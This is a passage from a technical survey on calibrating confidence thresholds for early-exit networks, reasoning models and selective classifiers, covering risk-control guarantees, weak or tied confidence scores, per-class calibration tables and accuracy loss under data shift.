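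Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, developed this approach for networks with a single raw-confidence threshold λ at all exits. They limit the rise in error compared with the full network, as Park and colleagues did for a network with one early exit:

$$R(\lambda) = \Pr(\text{returned label wrong}) - \Pr(\text{last exit's label wrong}).$$

An image increases R if the returned label is wrong and the last exit's label is right. It reduces R in the opposite case, called overthinking, so these images offset errors caused by stopping early. If the full network has an accuracy of 75% and R is at most 0.02, accuracy with early stopping is at least 73%.

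They offer two versions of the guarantee. One limits the average of R over possible held-out sets. With n examples, a largest possible loss of 1 and a limit ε, it uses the lowest threshold whose measured rise $\hat{R}$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

For 100 examples and ε = 0.05, this allows a measured rise of at most 4.05 percentage points, which means at most four additional errors. The other version's guarantee holds with probability 1 − α for the engineer's own held-out set. This version computes an upper bound on R at each threshold and accepts a threshold only if that threshold and all stricter ones pass.

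Jazbec and colleagues tested four early-exit networks on ImageNet with only 100 calibration images, repeating each test on 100 random splits. With an allowed rise of five points, the networks used on average 61% fewer layers with the first version and 46% fewer with the second, which was set to a failure probability of 0.1. The rise on test images stayed within the limit on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the stronger guarantee reduced the layer savings by less.

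Both proofs assume that a stricter threshold never increases R. Jazbec and colleagues justify this by noting that later exits are more accurate on average, which they confirmed on ImageNet. But raising the threshold affects only the images whose confidence is near it, and later exits could be worse on those. The assumption also doesn't seem to be enough for the version that limits the average. In a counterexample discussed by Aldirawi, Li and Guo, the true loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, yet the loss at the chosen threshold exceeds the limit on average.

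The version with probability 1 − α is safer. On a fixed grid of thresholds, it amounts to testing from the strictest downwards and stopping at the first failure, which is valid for any pattern of errors. If the error rises somewhere, the test may stop there and save less computation. This can happen in practice. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that risk did not change steadily with the threshold for many of its models and datasets, and used Learn then Test for that reason.

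The same test works with PCEE in place of raw confidence. The engineer fills the tables from one part of the held-out set, fixes a list of targets, and runs the complete loop on the other part for each target. The target t is then a setting to adjust, and the guarantee comes from counting the correct labels at the end. With 5,000 fresh images and a failure probability of 0.05, about 74.0% of the labels must be correct to guarantee an overall accuracy of 73%. The 73.97% that PCEE-WS reached on CIFAR-100 at t = 0.73 would fall just short, so the engineer would need a slightly stricter t.

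#### Errors among the earliest answers

A limit on the overall error allows poor answers at early exits if later ones make up for them. Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, studied this in a language model that reads a long text piece by piece and can answer a multiple-choice question before the end. They measured how often stopping early turned a right answer into a wrong one, and set a limit of 10% on that rate with a failure probability of 1%. A rule calibrated on 3,073 questions to control the overall average met the limit, but it stopped reading many texts at the first step, and the rate among the earliest answers tended to be above 10%.

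Their stronger rule keeps the rate within 10% among all answers given up to any step. Each step has its own threshold, which creates far too many combinations to test, so the program first searches for a promising set of thresholds and then tests only those candidates. The model stopped less often at the first step but still saved a lot of reading.

Ringel and colleagues consider it infeasible to give a guarantee for each exact stopping time without unrealistic assumptions. This is a serious obstacle for long texts, where few examples may stop at any given step. But a network with seven early exits and fixed thresholds may accept enough examples at each exit for an ordinary binomial bound.

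#### Reasoning models and thresholds that change during use

The same methods now apply to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, treat each piece of reasoning as an exit. One threshold stops the model when it is confident enough, and a second stops it when its confidence isn't rising fast enough, which saves computation on problems it is unlikely to solve. The second threshold addresses the hopeless cases that Kubaty and colleagues describe, separately from the confident answers.

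The two thresholds interact as neighbouring exits do, because problems that leave through one change the mix left for the other. Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first, then calibrate the lower one with the upper one in place. Adding the lower threshold could still break the limit for the upper one, though they expect this only in extreme cases.

A test of the method on competition mathematics used 50 calibration problems and 40 random splits. When thresholds were chosen using measured error alone, the error on new problems often exceeded the limit, especially for the lower threshold, which has more adjustable numbers. When they were chosen using an upper confidence bound on the error, the error stayed below the limit.

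*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) adjusts a shared threshold while the network is running, whereas all the procedures above fix theirs before use. The method tries different thresholds on incoming inputs and gradually favours those with the best balance of estimated correctness and computation. Networks ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast, with a loss in performance of less than 2%. Because the true labels are unknown during use, a second trained model estimates how trustworthy each confidence score is. The method has a proven bound on risk, but the bound's reliability depends on the accuracy of this estimate.

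## Limits: weak scores, mixed groups and changed data

More held-out examples and better-placed bins make the accuracies in a confidence-to-accuracy table more exact. But even an exact table is of little use if confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy can also differ greatly between classes without the table showing it, and the table goes out of date when the data change.

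### When confidence barely separates right from wrong

Suppose a second classifier labels the same 1,000 held-out examples as the classifier in the five-bin example. It also gets 774 right and has the same number of predictions in each bin, but its accuracy hardly rises with confidence:

| Raw confidence | Predictions | Correct, first classifier | Correct, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 52 (52%) | 74 (74%) |
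| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 93 (62%) | 114 (76%) |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 142 (71%) | 154 (77%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 250 | 205 (82%) | 195 (78%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 282 (94%) | 237 (79%) |

With t = 0.80, the program accepts 550 of the first classifier's predictions and none of the second's. Requiring 80% accuracy only on average doesn't help, because no cut-off gives the second classifier more than 79%. If these are its true accuracies, more examples won't help either. A low ECE doesn't rule out this problem, because even a score that is the same for every prediction can be perfectly calibrated.

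Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the quality of a score against a perfect ranking, which places every correct prediction above every wrong one. If a classifier's overall accuracy is a, the accuracy of the accepted set at coverage c can be at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

At 55% coverage, a perfect ranking of these predictions would give 100% accuracy. The first classifier reaches 88.5% and the second 78.5%. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because some inputs are ambiguous and no score can show in advance which of them the classifier will get right. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration does little to reduce the rest, because methods such as temperature scaling rarely change the predictions' order. Improving the order requires new information, such as the network's internal features or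 the outputs of several models.

Additional information can also make the order worse. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 92.9% and compared raw confidence with other scores. One was the entropy of the softmax outputs. Another was the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. Two more scores combined these signals with logistic regression. For each score, the program looked for the cut-off with the highest coverage whose Clopper–Pearson bound kept the error rate at or below 5%:

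| Score | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted test images | Coverage with 250 labels | With 500 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Confidence and entropy | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three signals | 34 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | 48 | none | none | 62.0% |

A weak score is most harmful when labels are scarce. The overall failure probability of 0.05 covered 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, so even a cut-off with no errors had to accept at least 171 examples to pass. With 250 labels, raw confidence had a cut-off that accepted 178 images, all classified correctly. The distance score ranked errors too high for any cut-off to pass. The experiment used one training run and a very simple distance, so a better measure of distance might still help.

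### Ties in the confidence of language models

A score can rank predictions well and still offer few usable cut-offs. Many programs ask a language model how confident it is, and the model tends to repeat a few round numbers. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted these numbers for nine models on three question sets, where each question had two possible answers, and kept 25 combinations of model and question set.

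The median combination had only six distinct confidence levels, with a range of one to thirteen. In the median case, 58% of the answers shared the most common level. The ranking was still often good, averaging 0.80 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of the two classes).

A program has to accept or reject all predictions with the same confidence together, unless it picks among them at random. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 250 have a confidence of 0.99 and 240 of those are right, while 580 have a confidence of 0.95 and 516 of those are right. If the target is 92% average accuracy, the program can accept the first group, but adding the second lowers accuracy to 91.1%. Coverage therefore stays at 25%, because the next possible step is 83%. Accepting about 330 of the 580 tied answers at random would meet the target at 58% coverage, but it would treat cases with identical scores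 differently.

With six distinct values, at least 44 of PCEE's 50 bins would be empty. But the ties make the table more reliable, because each value has many examples from which to estimate its accuracy fairly precisely.

Sun, Sun and Geng tested several ways to get more levels:

- **Asking for three decimals** made the ranking worse in all six combinations they tried. The added digits were mostly noise.
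- **Token probabilities**, which show how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" as its next word, gave 24 to 91 levels and a slightly better ranking. Only two of the nine models provided them.
- **Ten queries per question**, combined by logistic regression, gave a median of 228 levels when each query asked about a different aspect of the question. The largest group of ties shrank to 3% of the answers.

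The ten queries cost ten times as much and often didn't improve the ranking. Asking about different aspects ranked answers better than stated confidence in only four of the 25 combinations, and rephrasing the same question ten times did so in nine. The gains came mainly from weak models, and the ranking often got worse for strong ones. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may use more confidence levels.

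Token probabilities had a different problem. Between 65% and 94% of them were above 0.99. Temperature scaling spread them out without changing their order. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised coverage at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%, but only because the test restricted cut-offs to a fixed, evenly spaced list. Coverage would not have improved if the cut-off could have been placed anywhere. PCEE with 50 equal-width bins also has a fixed list of cut-offs and puts every confidence above 0.98 in one bin, so temperature scaling or equal-count bins could help when confidences cluster near 1.

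### When a bin mixes easy and hard classes

Suppose a classifier labels scans "healthy" or "diseased", and one bin holds 380 held-out predictions with 342 correct, an accuracy of 90%. Of the 300 scans labelled "healthy", 294 are correct, or 98%. Of the 80 labelled "diseased", 48 are correct, or 60%. With a target of 85%, the program accepts both labels, although two in five of the patients labelled "diseased" are healthy. A Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't reveal this because it covers both labels together, and more examples would only bring the bound closer to 90%.

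Gupta and Ramdas argue that the usual definition of calibration answers a question no patient asks. A patient who hears "you probably have disease D, with a confidence of 0.6" wants to know how often people with that same diagnosis and confidence have D. Ordinary calibration averages over everyone with a confidence of 0.6, whatever the diagnosis. Their alternative, *top-label calibration*, requires

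$$\Pr(Y = \ell \mid \hat{Y} = \ell,\ \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every label } \ell \text{ and every confidence } p.$$

If the program replaces confidence in the example bin with 0.90, the ordinary calibration error is zero. But the error measured separately for each label is 8 points for 300 scans and 30 points for 80, an average of 12.6 points per scan.

The same thing happens in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas found that a ResNet-50's accuracy and confidence on CIFAR-10 matched almost exactly in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Within that bin, though, the network was right only 20% of the time when it predicted one class and 90% when it predicted another. These two figures come from few images, because the eight bins between 0.1 and 0.9 contain only about 800 of the 10,000 test images. The evidence is firmer in the top bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was one percentage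 point overall but five points for a predicted class that made up about 8% of the test set. Across four networks, the top-label error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

The engineer can fix this by grouping the held-out examples by predicted label, building a separate table from each group, and looking up each new prediction in the table for its label. In the example, the program would then accept "healthy" predictions and send "diseased" ones to a doctor.

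#### What separate tables cost

A separate table for each class requires far more data. With five bins and an overall α of 0.05, each bin needs at least 44 examples, all correct, for its lower bound to reach 90%, or 220 examples in total. With 100 classes there are 500 bins, each with a failure probability of 0.0001, and each needs at least 88 examples, all correct. The total is then 44,000, even if the examples are spread evenly across the bins.

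Separate tables can increase error when there are too few examples. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and Ramdas used 5,000 held-out images, about 500 per class. Separate tables reduced the ResNet-50's top-label error from 0.025 to 0.020, and its largest error for any class and bin from 0.315 to 0.107. On CIFAR-100, the same number of images leaves only about 50 per class, or about three per bin with 15 bins, and separate tables raised the top-label error from 0.118 to 0.143.

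Many real data sets have even fewer examples of rare classes. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, which covers many kinds of wildlife. Even if the classifier gets all three plant examples right and the class gets the whole failure probability of 0.05, the lower bound on its accuracy is only 37%. An engineer can pool rare classes in one table, but the pooled accuracy may again hide differences between them.

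Octadion and colleagues tried to predict the correction for a class that has no held-out examples. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels, and adjusted the threshold for including each class. A network's last layer has one row of weights per class, and classes with similar rows are easy to confuse. They fitted a regression to the classes with enough examples to predict the threshold correction from features such as this similarity, then applied it to the remaining classes.

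On ImageNet, this made the sets include the true label 5.8 percentage points more often for the worst-served class without examples, and the sets' average size did not increase. The 95% interval for this gain was wide, from 0.6 to 11 points. On iNaturalist-2018, the regression was too inaccurate to use, and the method left the thresholds unchanged. The guarantee still holds only on average over all classes. Nobody seems to have tried the idea on a confidence-to-accuracy table.

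Checking such a method also requires enough test data. Octadion and colleagues could not demonstrate an improvement for the worst class with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even when they based the corrections on the test labels themselves.

#### Groups the table can't use

A table for each predicted label still doesn't limit how many diseased patients the classifier misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are diseased, and the classifier labels 50 of them "healthy", along with all the healthy patients. That label is then right 99.5% of the time and meets almost any accuracy target, but the classifier misses half the diseased patients. The program can't use a table for each *true* class, because it doesn't know the true class of a new case.

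The engineer can split the table by any information available when the program makes a prediction, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age. In Zhou and Wang's test on AI-generated images, the error rate differed widely between image generators. The table could not have been split by generator, however, because a detector has no way to look up which generator made a new image.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

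All the guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out examples. Even a separate lower bound for each bin fails if accuracy within the bin falls below it. In the five-bin example, the top bin has a lower bound of 90%. If a new scanner reduces the bin's true accuracy to 80% without changing the confidences, the program keeps accepting the same predictions, and the table still shows 94% for that bin.

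Accuracy can also fall because the mix of classes changes. In the bin with 300 "healthy" and 80 "diseased" predictions, accuracy would fall from 90% to 79% if the two labels were predicted equally often, even if each label stayed as accurate as before. A separate table for each label would protect the user in that case, but not if the accuracy of each label also fell.

Gogulapati named ShiftGuard for its aim of protecting a classifier from such changes, but tested it only on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the results do not show how the certified cut-offs would perform on altered images. The published code can corrupt images for use in a later study.

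#### Cut-offs from one laboratory at three others

An older study shows what can happen in practice. Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2020), in *Tailored for Real-World*, built a system that sorts microscope slides of skin tissue into four broad groups. They trained it on slides from one laboratory and used about 760 others from the same place to choose three confidence cut-offs, which gave average accuracies of 90%, 95% and 98% there. They then applied the same cut-offs to 13,537 slides from three other laboratories, which prepared their tissue differently and used different scanners:

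| Accuracy at the first laboratory | Confidence cut-off | Accuracy at the other three | Specimens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 83% | 81% |
| 95% | 0.76 | 94% | 46% |
| 98% | 0.99 | 98% | 20% |

The strictest cut-off kept its accuracy, but it left four fifths of the specimens to the pathologists. The error rate at the loosest cut-off rose from 10% to 17%. Sampling error in choosing the cut-off can't explain that increase, because an accuracy of 90% measured on roughly 700 slides has a standard error of only about one percentage point.

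The fall might have been larger without adjustments. Ianni and colleagues used one network to standardise the appearance of the slides, and retrained the final classifier for each laboratory with about 520 labelled slides. The accuracy measured at each cut-off applied only to the classifier before retraining, so a guarantee would have required new measurements even if the slides had looked the same everywhere.

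#### Estimating accuracy without new labels

After deployment, predictions usually arrive without correct labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present a tool called MOVAL that estimates accuracy on such data. It calibrates the classifier's confidence on labelled data from the original source, then averages the calibrated confidence over the new cases. With a confidence-to-accuracy table, the equivalent estimate is

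$$\hat{A} = \sum_m v_m a_m,$$

where $v_m$ is the share of new predictions in bin m. If more of the new cases fall in the less accurate bins, the estimate falls.

MOVAL calibrates each class separately. Li and colleagues explain that a classifier trained mainly on common classes tends to be overconfident about these classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can widen the difference. MOVAL also combines several kinds of confidence score. On real-world classification tasks, its estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods.

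The tool gives no guarantee for single predictions, and its estimate depends on the confidences. In the example with the new scanner, accuracy in the top bin fell to 80% while the confidences stayed the same, so the formula above would give the same estimate as before. A steady estimate therefore doesn't prove that the table is still correct, though a falling one is a good reason to collect labels.

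#### Refreshing the table

Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that PCEE works poorly on data unlike the held-out set. They suggest continuously updating the tables with fresh data, or adding an "I don't know" class so that the network can decline to answer, but they tested neither. The added class works only if the network assigns unfamiliar inputs to it.

Fresh data can update the table only if someone labels them, because without a label there is no way to tell whether a prediction was correct. In a clinic, doctors label the rejected cases as part of their work. These labels cover only the bins that the program already rejects, so the clinic also has to check a random sample of accepted predictions, where a fall in accuracy does harm. An early-exit network that answers every input passes no cases to a doctor, so its owner has to arrange all the labelling.

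A small sample is enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. Suppose a bin's accuracy was 94%, and someone checks 50 new predictions from it, raising an alarm if seven or more are wrong. The alarm goes off about 90% of the time if accuracy has dropped to 80%, and about 3% of the time if it hasn't changed. With weekly checks, however, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 78%, so regular checks need a stricter rule or a bound that allows for repeated testing.

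Rebuilding the table takes many more labels. A table as detailed as PCEE's for CIFAR needs 5,000 labels, or about 83 hours of work at one minute each. Adding exits doesn't increase this number, since the same labelled image can be used to check every exit. Proving high accuracy also takes many labels. With α = 0.05, a laboratory that wants to confirm 98% accuracy above a single cut-off needs at least 149 accepted slides with no errors among them. Ianni and colleagues set aside only about 100 slides per laboratory for validation.

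Keeping the old examples reduces labeling but can hide the change. If 80 of 100 fresh predictions in the top bin are correct, adding them to the original 282 out of 300 gives an accuracy of 90.5%, although the current accuracy is probably near 80%. Discarding the old examples removes this bias but leaves only 100 examples, which give a lower bound of about 69% with a failure probability of 0.01. If the data keep changing, even the fresh examples may be out of date by the time there are enough of them.
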